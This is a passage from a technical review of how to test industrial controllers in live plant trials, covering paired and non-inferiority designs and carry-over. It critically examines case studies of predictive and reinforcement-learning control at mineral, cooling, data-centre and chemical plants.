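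A trial with four pairs can detect only a large effect. In the running example, with independent shifts and one-day periods, an average difference of zero over four pairs would still be compatible with a loss of 7.7 units per shift.

Pairing works because neighbouring periods tend to have similar feed and equipment. Vizcarra and Napier-Munn (2026), in *Experimental Design for Continuous Improvement and Optimisation*, describe a test of a flotation cell, a tank in which air bubbles lift valuable mineral out of ground ore. The aim was to find out whether the cell improved lead recovery, which varied by about 12 percentage points from day to day. Over 30 pairs, recovery averaged 88.6% with the cell on and 87.3% with it off, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.3 ± 0.7 points. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two halves of a pair, so pairing removed roughly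 70% of the variance in the comparison.

They also recommend choosing the order within each pair at random. In their experience, recovery is often higher on night shifts than on day shifts, and a fixed order could give one controller every night shift.

People can still influence the result when the controllers alternate. Hulbert warns that they tend to wait for good operation before starting a test period and to discard "abnormal" data afterwards, so he advises setting the rules for rejecting data in advance. A new controller may also reveal that the old one was badly tuned. Plant staff then have to decide whether to compare the new controller with the old one as it ran or as it could run after retuning.

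### A test of "no worse"

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that a controller is no worse, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too short to detect a real loss. With ten pairs of shifts, about a week's trial, the test would miss a loss of 5 units a shift roughly six times in ten.

Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test for this purpose. They first choose a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate. As *Through the looking glass* explains, the new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above minus that margin. For a plant trial, the steps are as follows:

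1. Management chooses a tolerable loss, such as 2 units a shift.
2. The plant runs the planned number of pairs.
3. The analyst calculates the average of new minus old, and a lower limit that would exceed the true difference in only 5% of trials.
4. The new controller passes if the lower limit is above −2.

The required number of pairs is

pairs = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × SD² × (1 − correlation) / (tolerance + true gain)²

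The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% error rate. The test is one-sided because the plant is guarding against a loss. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a controller with the assumed true gain passes. SD is the standard deviation of one shift's margin, which is 8 in the example, and the correlation is between the margins of the two shifts in a pair.

If the two controllers perform equally well on average and shifts are independent, a tolerance of 2 requires 6.18 × 128 / 4 ≈ 198 pairs of shifts. That is 396 shifts, or 132 days.

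| Tolerated loss per shift | True gain per shift | Correlation within pairs | Pairs | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 21 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 99 | 66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 792 | 528 |

The formula assumes that the standard deviation is known. A t-test estimates it from the trial, so it requires another pair or two. A plant can estimate the standard deviation and the correlation before the trial from its records of the incumbent controller.

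Halving the tolerance makes the trial four times as long. A tolerance of 5 units a shift, the same allowance as an alpha of 0.05 in a conservative bandit, takes three weeks to test, but losing 5 units every shift would add up to 5,475 units over a year. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice, and that a superiority trial should be able to detect the same difference. For measurements on a continuous scale, the two kinds of trial then need the same sample size, so the example plant would need the same 198 pairs to detect a real gain of 2 units.

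The required length of a trial depends heavily on how much better the new controller is assumed to be. *The antihypertensive efficacy of a quadruple single-pill combination*, the protocol for a trial in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, sets a margin of 2.5 mmHg of blood pressure and calculates that each group needs 16 patients, assuming the new treatment is 5 mmHg better. If there is no true difference, the same formula gives 142 per group. A vendor confident of a gain could propose a two-week plant trial in the same way, but a controller only as good as the incumbent would usually fail it.

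The trial also puts margin at risk. If the new controller earns 70 a shift, running it for 198 shifts costs 5,940 units, whereas the conservative bandit would have dropped it after one shift. The plant therefore needs a rule for stopping early if losses are large. Stopping early for good results needs more care, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result raises the error rate above 5%. Vizcarra and Napier-Munn cite a version of the paired trial that allows early stopping with the same control of risk, and report that it often shortens trials by about half.

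### When one shift resembles the next

Plant results are seldom independent from one period to the next. *A modified paired t-test for the analysis of plant trials* (Napier-Munn and Meyer, 1999) shows that figures such as daily metal recovery follow a first-order autoregressive model, in which each day's deviation from the average is a fixed fraction of the previous day's deviation plus a new random amount. The paper uses this model to modify the paired t-test, which normally treats the pair differences as independent. The modified test needs fewer trials to reach a given level of confidence, and this advantage grows with the fraction carried over from the previous day. The paper also gives a formula for the number of pairs needed.

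In the running example, suppose the fraction of an effect that lasts from one shift to the next is 0.5, and the incumbent always runs first in each pair. Good feed that arrives in the second shift of a pair makes the new controller look better, but some of the effect lasts into the next shift and makes the incumbent look better too. The two errors partly cancel. Over a long trial, the factor (1 − correlation) in the formula becomes (1 − fraction) / (1 + fraction), and the plant needs 66 pairs instead of 99. If the plant tosses a coin to set the order within each pair, the errors are as likely to add up as to cancel, and it needs 99 pairs again.

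Autocorrelation has the opposite effect when each controller runs for a long stretch. With the same fraction of 0.5, a week of 21 shifts under one controller gives only as much information about its average as seven or eight independent shifts.

### Effects that outlast a switch

These calculations assume that one controller's actions do not affect the other's results, which is not true of the fouled heat exchanger in the earlier example. Suppose that once the exchanger is fouled, the alternative earns 94 a shift and the incumbent earns 90. In a trial that alternates between them, the alternative would appear 4 units better, although a plant that ran only the incumbent would earn 100 a shift.

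Researchers who study online marketplaces call on/off trials switchback experiments and have analysed this carry-over in detail. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) considers systems in which the effect of the past fades exponentially. With standard designs, the error shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error requires a trial eight times as long. Without carry-over, a trial four times as long would be enough. Discarding the data from a burn-in period after each switch almost restores this faster rate.

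Burn-in still lengthens the trial. If the carry-over lasts one shift, the example plant could switch controllers once a day and discard the data from the first shift after each switch. With a tolerance of 2 and independent shifts, the trial would then take 198 days instead of 132. If a deposit lasts 30 shifts, the plant would have to discard ten days of data after every switch or clean the exchanger each time.

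*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends an interval between switches about as long as the carry-over, which is the time a controller's effects last after a switch. If they last two hours, operators would choose a controller at random every two hours. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) finds that it is better to switch less often when carry-over lasts longer and more often when the immediate effect is larger.

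### When a plant can switch only once

Some changes take effect too slowly for a trial to alternate between old and new. *The perils of conducting plant trials* (Greet, 2024) describes a change of grinding balls at the Ernest Henry copper mine in Australia. The old balls would take about eight months to wear away, so Greet's company, the supplier Magotteaux, compared at least three months of shift samples from before the change with at least three months from after it.

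Napier-Munn (2008), in *Some Practical Problems in Running Statistically Valid Plant Trials, and Their Solution*, recommends regression in such cases. To adjust for covariates, which are measured factors such as feed grade that affect the result, the analyst fits an equation that predicts performance from them and from a term that is 1 when the new condition applies and 0 otherwise. He considers a paired trial better than any of the methods for a single switch.

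At Ernest Henry, the simple comparison gave a gain of 2.2 ± 0.6 percentage points in copper recovery, and a regression with several variables gave 2.0 ± 0.7. The agreement suggests that the measured differences in feed did not produce the gain, but regression cannot adjust for unmeasured differences.

Adjusting for covariates can also shorten an on/off trial. If feed grade explains half the variance between independent shifts, adjusting for it reduces the required number of pairs from 198 to 99. However, the covariate must be something the controller cannot change, or the adjustment may remove part of the controller's effect.

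### Sixty-seven days at an iron-ore mill

*Performance Assessments of an Advanced Control System in an Iron Ore* (Costa, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an on/off trial of advanced process control at a plant run by Mineração Usiminas in Brazil. The plant has a single large ball mill, and the existing controller was a set of basic PID loops. The new system used model predictive control, with a further layer that raised the feed rate when conditions were steady.

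The controllers alternated weekly for 67 days, with five weeks planned for each. The researchers excluded 13 days, mainly for maintenance and unsuitable ore, and filtered out data from unsteady operation. A Shapiro-Wilk test showed that the data were not normally distributed, so the researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, for throughput and energy, and Levene's test, which compares spread, for pulp density and product size.

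They also divided the 28 days with the new system into 9 on which a limit on the level of a tank restricted the controller for less than 35% of the time and 19 on which it did so for longer.

| Measure | Off | On, all 28 days | On, 9 less restricted days | On, other 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, tonnes per hour | 541.2 | 553.7 | 571.7 | 545.1 |
| Standard deviation of pulp density, g/cm³ | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
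| Standard deviation of coarse share of product, percentage points | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 1.58 |
| Energy, kWh per tonne of fine product | 12.45 | 12.17 | 11.82 | 12.33 |

Over all 28 days, throughput rose by 2.3% and density became steadier, but product size became less steady. The published abstract instead gives the results for the 9 days, including a rise in throughput from 541 to 571 tonnes per hour. The 2.3% is the fairer estimate, because the controller influences whether the limit applies by adding water to the tank, and the researchers compared its better days with all the incumbent's days.

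Weekly alternation was a sound choice, as it protected the comparison from slow changes in the ore and left time for each switch to take effect. The statistical analysis is weaker. The Mann-Whitney test assumes independent readings, but many of the more than 19 million records were taken seconds apart and are nearly identical. The trial provided only about five pairs of weeks, so a t-test would find a gain of 12.5 tonnes per hour significant only if the differences between paired weeks had a standard deviation below about 13. The paper reports no p-values or confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell how large a loss the trial ruled out.

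The filters removed 20% of the incumbent's data and 9% of the new system's. They excluded periods when throughput was below 450 tonnes per hour, although throughput was one of the results the trial measured. If the incumbent caused more of those slow periods, excluding them hid part of the new system's benefit.

The old controller also had an obvious fault before the project. One loop added water to keep the tank 80% full while another pumped it down toward 20%, so the pumps ran continuously at full speed. Fixing that conflict might have provided some of the gain without a new controller. One of the paper's authors works for Andritz, which sells the system.

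### Level control in flotation

Several careful comparisons of controllers come from flotation plants, partly because a small gain in recovery is worth a lot of money. When the pulp level in one tank swings, the disturbance travels to the others and mineral is lost. In *Evaluation of advanced industrial control projects*, Craig and Henning (2000) used level control as a case study in measuring a controller's benefit after commissioning, to a required level of statistical significance. They then calculated cash flow from the measured improvement rather than from the reduction in variation that a pre-project estimate assumes. Craig and Koch used a similar problem to demonstrate experiment design, and noted that such methods were routine in biology and social science but largely unknown in process control.

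Hulbert reports that his employer, Mintek, compared its FloatStar level controller with ordinary proportional-integral control at the same setpoints. The tests almost always showed a statistically significant gain in recovery of around 1%. The gain therefore came from steadier operation rather than better setpoints.

*The evolution of level control and its role in advanced control*, by Lowes, Curtis and Garside, describes work at the Northparkes mine in Australia, where replacing faulty valves reduced level deviations from about 50 mm to 10 mm. They then added an optimiser that chose setpoints for the PID loops, and on/off trials showed a 1.21% benefit in recovery. If they had instead compared the optimiser's results with the period before the valve work, they would have credited it with both improvements.

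Greet describes a short on/off trial at another Australian mine, Prominent Hill, that compared software that adjusted the flotation settings with the operators. The grade of the copper concentrate rose by 0.85 ± 0.41 percentage points. The only result given for copper recovery is "no difference", with no confidence interval, which does not establish that recovery was no worse. The mine agreed to a longer trial, due to start in 2020. The pandemic, new instruments, staff changes and a change of owner delayed it, and it had not begun when Greet gave the lecture in 2024.

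## What did live trials in cooling plants show against the existing controls?

The trials at mills and flotation plants tested predictive controllers and optimisers. For reinforcement learning, one of the fullest accounts of a live trial against an existing controller is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). It describes experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a university, where a single chiller plant cooled several buildings. The other was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

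A chiller plant supplies cold water, which absorbs heat from the air inside the building. Large refrigeration machines called chillers move that heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. The existing controller at both sites was a Sequence of Operations, a set of fixed rules that engineers write from experience and basic physics. The rules determine which equipment runs and what the setpoints are, and ordinary control loops hold those setpoints.

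### How the learning controller chose its settings

The learning controller, BCOOLER, took over the choice of setpoints and left the loops below in place. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Every five minutes it did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, that satisfied every limit on the settings themselves.
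2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach.
3. It discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit on a measurement, with a safety margin that grew with the disagreement among the ten networks.
4. In 95% of cases it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In the other 5% it tried something that looked promising but uncertain.

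The system retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far. The engineers wrote separate rules for the number of running chillers, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks could not plan that far ahead.

### Three months of alternating days

At each site, BCOOLER and the existing controller ran the plant on alternate days for about three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover to limit carry-over. They sorted the remaining hours into buckets by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each bucket, and averaged the differences, weighting each bucket by the time spent in it.

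BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the commercial complex, based only on the order in which Luo and colleagues mention the sites.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. Three months of alternation provide about 45 pairs of days. If the pairs were independent, a 9% saving would be statistically significant as long as the differences within pairs had a standard deviation below about 30 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole saving, but it could shift the figure by several points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the 95% interval would run from 4.5% to 13.5%.

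Two hours may also be too short for some effects to appear. Luo and colleagues report that deposits on heat exchangers reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, so daily alternation between controllers cannot show which one caused them.

### Savings that depended on the weather

BCOOLER saved the most energy compared with the existing controls when the weather was cool and the load was low. It saved less on hot days with a high load. The researchers suggest that there is little left to optimise when equipment is running close to full capacity. Both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the average saving could be different over a full year with a long summer.

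This pattern also affects what the average means. Suppose a plant under the existing controller draws 200 kW in mild weather and 800 kW in hot weather, and the learning controller saves 15% and 3% respectively. With equal time in both conditions, the average of the percentages is 9%, but total energy use falls by 5.4%. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they averaged percentages or amounts of energy.

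The savings also grew during the trial. The paper offers three possible explanations: the model improved with more data, engineers fixed the software, and autumn weather left more room for savings. Gains from learning or software fixes should last, but a gain from autumn weather would disappear the following summer.

An ablation, which removes one component at a time to measure its contribution, could have helped separate the causes of the savings. But the trial was too short to test each version in a range of weather. The savings can therefore be attributed only to the whole package, including the handwritten rules for the chillers.

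### How good was the incumbent?

Engineers had tuned the existing controller's rules while preparing the buildings for the trial, so Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant than it did in the trial. The tuned controller is the better comparison for an owner who wants to know whether learning beats a well-kept conventional controller.

Even so, the rules had room for improvement. In a sample of comparable operating conditions that the researchers plotted, the existing controls held the condenser water, which carries heat to the cooling towers, at a constant temperature setpoint. BCOOLER usually chose a lower setpoint. The towers then used more power, but the chillers saved more than the towers added. An engineer could write a rule that varies this setpoint with the weather.

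*When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a simulation study of an office building in Brisbane, suggests how much such a rule might achieve. A learner that adjusted the condenser water beat a well-chosen rule by only 1.3%, and the margin for the chilled-water temperature was 0.18%. When the task was cooling the building before electricity prices rose, a hand-tuned rule cut costs by 12.0% and the learner by only 5.6%.

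The learner had a clearer advantage when the simulated plant could store chilled water. It cut the weekly cost by 7.8%, more than either rule, one of which saved 3.9%. BCOOLER predicted energy use only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not have planned storage over a day. Its savings came from the kind of decision that a good rule handled almost as well, at least in the Brisbane simulation. A third trial arm with an improved rule would have shown how much of the 9% and 13% savings required learning.

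BCOOLER also compensated for a faulty sensor. The shared supply pipe had an upper limit of 45°F, and one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. BCOOLER set that chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F in the pipe and avoided unnecessary cooling. Recalibrating the sensor would have given the existing controller the same benefit.

### A few weeks to reach parity

The plant had less than a year of records from the existing controller. That controller followed deterministic rules and never changed many of the settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Their predictions were accurate on the records but barely changed when the researchers changed a setting, so they were useless for choosing settings. Certificates of safe policy improvement also fail when the records lack this variation.

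To detect the problem, the researchers built tests from engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers instead of one should raise energy use at a load of 200 tons and lower it at 800 (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). They then cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, which sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error but made the networks respond to the settings.

Some effects were still missing, including that of the condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. To address this, the researchers trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the existing controller had produced about ten times as much.

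Live operation produced only about 300 samples a day, and the facility manager expected BCOOLER to match the existing controls within a few weeks. If BCOOLER ran every other day, it would collect about 3,000 samples in three weeks, of which only about 150 would come from deliberate exploration.

The manager's expectation is closer to a checkpoint than a running floor, since it tolerates a weak start. It would also be hard to verify in three weeks, which contain only about ten pairs of days. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the non-inferiority formula gives a smallest testable loss of about 8%. A manager could therefore rule out a severe loss by then, but could not confirm that the new controller performs as well as the old one.

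### Eighty-three constraints

The researchers worked with Trane and the facility managers to write 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the measurements. BCOOLER could always satisfy the constraints on settings because it generated only permitted ones. Whether it satisfied the constraints on measurements depended on its predictions, and the managers accepted a small number of violations.

BCOOLER satisfied the measurement constraints most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. The existing controller also broke some of them, partly because people had set certain limits too tightly. Nobody had needed to express these limits as formulas before, and managers could easily recognise bad situations but could not list them all in advance.

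Some combinations of constraints left BCOOLER with no permitted action. In other cases, the researchers noticed that the existing controller was making moves that the constraints forbade BCOOLER to make, and they relaxed those constraints with Trane's agreement. This affects the comparison between the two controllers, because a learner with stricter limits than the existing controller starts at a disadvantage, and relaxing the limits during a trial changes the controller being tested.

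The existing controller remained the default throughout. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept BCOOLER's settings, and the building management system could still change any that were unsafe. Control returned to the existing controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either partner could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, but only Trane could switch it back on.

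If BCOOLER returned control to the incumbent mainly in difficult conditions, the incumbent would have run the plant during the hardest hours of BCOOLER's days. Counting those hours in the incumbent's results, or leaving them out, could make BCOOLER look better than it was. The paper does not explain how the researchers treated them. Grouping whole days by the controller scheduled to run would avoid this problem.

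### Google's and Meta's data centres

BCOOLER grew out of earlier work on Google's own data centres, where the evidence is thinner. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says that the 40% cut in cooling energy Google reported in 2016 later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that shows what kind of controller ran. Luo and colleagues partly answer this doubt by describing their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, but that description does not give the trial design behind the 40% figure or identify the controller it was measured against.

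Rawat's survey accepts the BCOOLER trials as live field evidence, but as two experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also finds that carefully measured gains over incumbent systems, in fields such as ride dispatch and advertising, are typically 1% or 2%. The BCOOLER savings of 9% and 13% are well above that, which is another reason to ask how much a better set of rules would have saved.

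Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports a pilot that began in 2021 in one data-centre region. The existing controller was a building management system that calculated the required airflow from a few inputs, typically server power use, the temperature of the air reaching the servers and a pressure difference. A policy trained on a physics-based simulator took over setting the airflow. Over a couple of years, the supply fans used 20% less energy on average, and water use fell by 4%. Temperatures stayed within specification.

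Fan power rises roughly with the cube of airflow, so a 20% saving requires only about 7% less air. Meta does not describe a controlled trial or explain how it estimated what the old system would have used. Its article includes a chart comparing the new setpoint with the old system's over a week. If the old system calculated its setpoint from current temperatures, the comparison may exaggerate the saving. Less airflow can warm the air around the servers, which would make the old system calculate a higher setpoint than if it had been in control all along.

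### Offline learning in a Chinese data centre

The 2026 paper on digital twins also cites savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. That trial ran in 2024 in two server rooms of a large commercial site in China. The existing controllers were the default PID controllers on 10 or 11 air-cooling units per room. The researchers trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from each room, without a simulator, and let it set the fan speeds and water valves.

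The operator let the policy control four units at first, then six, then all of them. The table shows the energy used by all of a room's air-cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by its servers.

| Period in 2024 | Units under the learned policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May, 14 hours in all | None | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 7–9 May, 21.5 hours in all | 4 | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
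| 23–29 September | 6 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 30 October–1 November (B), 11–12 November (A) | All | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The headline savings of 20% and 21% compare a few days in autumn with a few hours in May. Dividing by the servers' energy use adjusts for server load but not for other changes over the six months. The May results are a closer comparison, with matching times of day and similar loads, and they show savings of 14–18%. But they cover only five consecutive days, and the policy always ran second.

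A longer test in room B ran the policy on four units for two weeks from 17 June, then the PID controllers for the next two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. This evidence is weaker than BCOOLER's because the test switched controllers only once, while BCOOLER's alternated them daily.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the researchers observed no violations of the temperature limits. Its training data came from controllers that sometimes held the fan speeds almost constant. The researchers made up for some of the missing variation by building in knowledge of how heat moves between the units and the sensors. Plant records can therefore be enough to train a better policy even when they vary too little to certify one beforehand.

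### Energy outside the measured boundary

The Chinese policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly wider. This reduces the electricity used by the air-cooling units but can raise the electricity used by the pumps and chillers that supply the water. The percentages in the table do not include the pumps and chillers. The savings were also small compared with the energy that the servers used, at most 0.9% of it in room A.

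BCOOLER's result has a similar limit because its reward covered only the chiller plant. If it supplied warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building might have had to move more air to provide the same cooling, and the 9% and 13% figures would not include the fans' energy use.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) calculates how much a trial can overestimate savings when it controls only some rooms. In the paper's simulated example, a new controller lets one quarter of a heated building run cooler for five days. This cuts that part's heating cost by $1.83, or 18%. But heat leaks into it from the other rooms, raising their heating cost by $1.21, so the building saves only $0.62. If the controlled room has no outside walls and energy prices change slowly, none of the apparent saving is real.

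Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 described trials that controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings. The Chinese trial avoided this error within each room by counting all the units there, including those still under PID control.

The 80 papers are among 104 on homes and commercial buildings that Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. They judged that 71% of the 104 used trial designs that may give unreliable estimates. In the remaining commercial trials, the average cost saving was 13%, with longer trials given more weight. This average makes BCOOLER's results look plausible, but it is weak evidence about learning specifically, because it combines predictive control with reinforcement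 learning and most of the field trials used predictive control. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported the costs of installing and maintaining the controller or discussed related difficulties, so the energy savings may not have saved money overall.

### No floor under the energy savings

None of these systems came with a guarantee relative to the existing controller. BCOOLER relied on constraints and on returning control to the existing controller. Meta trained its policy in a simulator before using it, and the Chinese operator expanded its policy's control in stages. The Chinese method also penalised actions that differed from the recorded ones, and BCOOLER penalised uncertain predictions. Both penalties resemble the caution in safe policy improvement, but neither came with a stated slack (zeta) or probability of failure (delta).

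*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, also emphasises physical limits. It describes learners that first imitate existing behaviour and then pass every action through a correction step. This approach greatly reduced temperature violations compared with penalising them in the reward, and it still saved power. The approach does not guarantee that energy use will stay below the existing controller's.

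BCOOLER's automatic fallback had the same gap. It responded to broken constraints and missing actions but not to high energy use. A version that kept everyone comfortable while using 20% more energy would have stayed in control on its days until a person noticed and switched it off.

The alternating schedule gave some protection against such a loss. If a learner uses 10% more energy than the incumbent on its days, the total over each pair of days is 5% higher than if the incumbent had run on both. With alpha at 0.05, that would just meet Deb and colleagues' cost limit at the end of each pair, provided the incumbent runs first and one controller's day does not affect the next. The incumbent's days also give a current estimate of the baseline, so an operator could have added an energy check to the fallback without relying on old records.

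## What has reinforcement learning been compared with in chemical and other process plants?

In the cooling trials, learning controllers replaced automatic rules and control loops. In chemical, power and water plants, the best-known learning controllers took over decisions that operators had made by hand. There have been few live trials of either kind. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes real deployments in chemical processing and power generation as rare, and most of the work that Bloor and colleagues surveyed used simulations.

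### Two valves in Yokkaichi

One of the fullest accounts comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials, part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat from other processes supplies some of the column's heat, and steam supplies the rest. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain and snow made this harder by suddenly changing the air temperature.

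The staff had tried to automate the valves with the plant's ordinary control system and with APC, without success, as they explain in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa, the automation vendor that supplied the new controller, had developed its learning algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy and went through four stages:

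1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the algorithm learned a policy on it in about 30 trials.
2. They checked the policy against past records, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves itself for 35 days without a break.

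Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met the required standards and that the column needed basically no human intervention. Operators phoned one member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller now keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff would like to reach 2%.

The column then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the controller resumed running it in April. ENEOS announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023. It had been in use for more than four years when Control Global published *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). That article reports a talk by an ENEOS manager, Yoshiro Sakura, at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

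### What 35 days can establish

ENEOS wanted a column that ran itself, made on-spec product and drew most of its energy from waste heat. The column also had to run for at least 30 days entirely under the new controller, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president. None of these criteria compares the controller with the operators.

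The saving in labour is clear even without a comparison, since operators making one adjustment every 15 minutes would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in 35 days.

Product quality is harder to judge, because the operators also made on-spec product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. If upsets had occurred at random about once a month under the operators, the column would still have had about a 31% chance of going 35 days without one. With 95% confidence, a clean run of that length rules out only rates above one upset every 12 days. The years of service since then could provide much stronger evidence, but only if upsets were counted both before and after the change.

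### A 40% saving in steam

Yokogawa's 2022 release gave no figure for the energy saving, but Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use and the related CO2 emissions had fallen by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was, for example, a fifth of the unit's steam, total steam use fell by 8%.

The word "previously" suggests a before-and-after comparison, and the supply of waste heat may have changed between the two periods. Suppose the column needs 100 units of heat and gets 75 from waste heat and 25 from steam. If waste heat rises to 85, steam falls to 15, a drop of 40%. A controller could achieve this by recovering 13% more waste heat, but the same drop would occur if other parts of the plant produced 13% more of it.

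The companies' releases do not give the amount of steam, the periods compared or the supply of waste heat in each. They also do not make clear which version of the policy achieved the saving. According to Yokogawa's 2023 release, the same model could remain in use after the shutdown, but in the later interviews Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022. If the interviews are right, different policies ran during the 35-day test and most of the following year.

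The plant could have run an on/off trial, because operators could stop the controller at any time and take over the valves. It could also have added a third arm in which operators followed the policy's recommendations, as they had done for six months. If that arm had saved nearly as much steam as automatic control, most of the benefit would have come from better decisions, and automation would mainly have saved labour.

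### A task chosen because automation had failed

Sakura told the conference that ENEOS did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. The team looked for a process that still needed frequent attention from operators and found this column. That was a sensible place to start, and the result gives operators with a similar manual task some reason to expect a benefit. But operators of a plant with a well-maintained APC system can learn almost nothing from it about whether a learning controller would do worse.

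The accounts do not describe how much effort the staff put into the earlier APC attempt. An article in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) lists slow implementation among APC's weaknesses and gives a typical time of seven to eight months. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months, though part of that was spent proving the method was safe to use. A fair comparison would give APC engineers the same simulator and a similar amount of time.

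Operators also differ from a PID loop as a baseline. Their results varied with their expertise, so the average operator may have used much more steam than the best one. But their records probably contain the variety that safe policy improvement needs. Yokogawa trained the policy on a simulator rather than on these records, and relied on engineers and operators to check it.

The plant's protection includes rule-based limits on the policy, the existing alarms and interlocks, and a return to conventional operation if something goes wrong. But after four years of not adjusting the valves, the operators who would take over may be less skilled than those in the original comparison.

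### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP agents control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs the gases and steam then drives them out. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and much less manual intervention.

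The company calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way. It doesn't name the previous controller or say how long the comparison lasted. If the incoming gas contained less acid gas after the change, the plant would have needed less amine and steam under any controller, so steam per tonne of acid gas removed would be a better measure.

### An hour at a coal-fired power station

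The power-station case has more technical detail but a much shorter test. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system deployed at four coal-fired plants in China. Most such plants have semi-automatic controls and rely heavily on their operators' experience. The system recommends settings for fuel, air and water, and the operators apply them.

The researchers trained each policy on one to two years of records, or one to two million time steps. They left out older data because the equipment had changed or deteriorated since then. The training worked as follows:

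1. A neural network learned from the records how the plant responds to each action, and then served as a simulator.
2. The algorithm discarded simulated steps whose outcomes changed a lot when it added small random errors to the inputs.
3. It checked how common the remaining combinations of state and action were in the records, and reduced the reward for uncommon ones.
4. It trained the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps, with a penalty intended to keep the cost of constraint violations below a set limit.

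The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. In step 3, the algorithm divides the reward by a number that is 1 for familiar actions and larger for unfamiliar ones. This lowers the reward for unfamiliar actions only if rewards are positive, as the paper assumes. If the reward were the negative of energy use, dividing −100 by 2 would give −50 and make an unfamiliar action look better.

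Like SPIBB, the method stays cautious where data are scarce, but it doesn't copy the operators' behaviour there. The researchers tested it on benchmark problems and on the plants themselves, without a guarantee that it would do at least as well as the operators.

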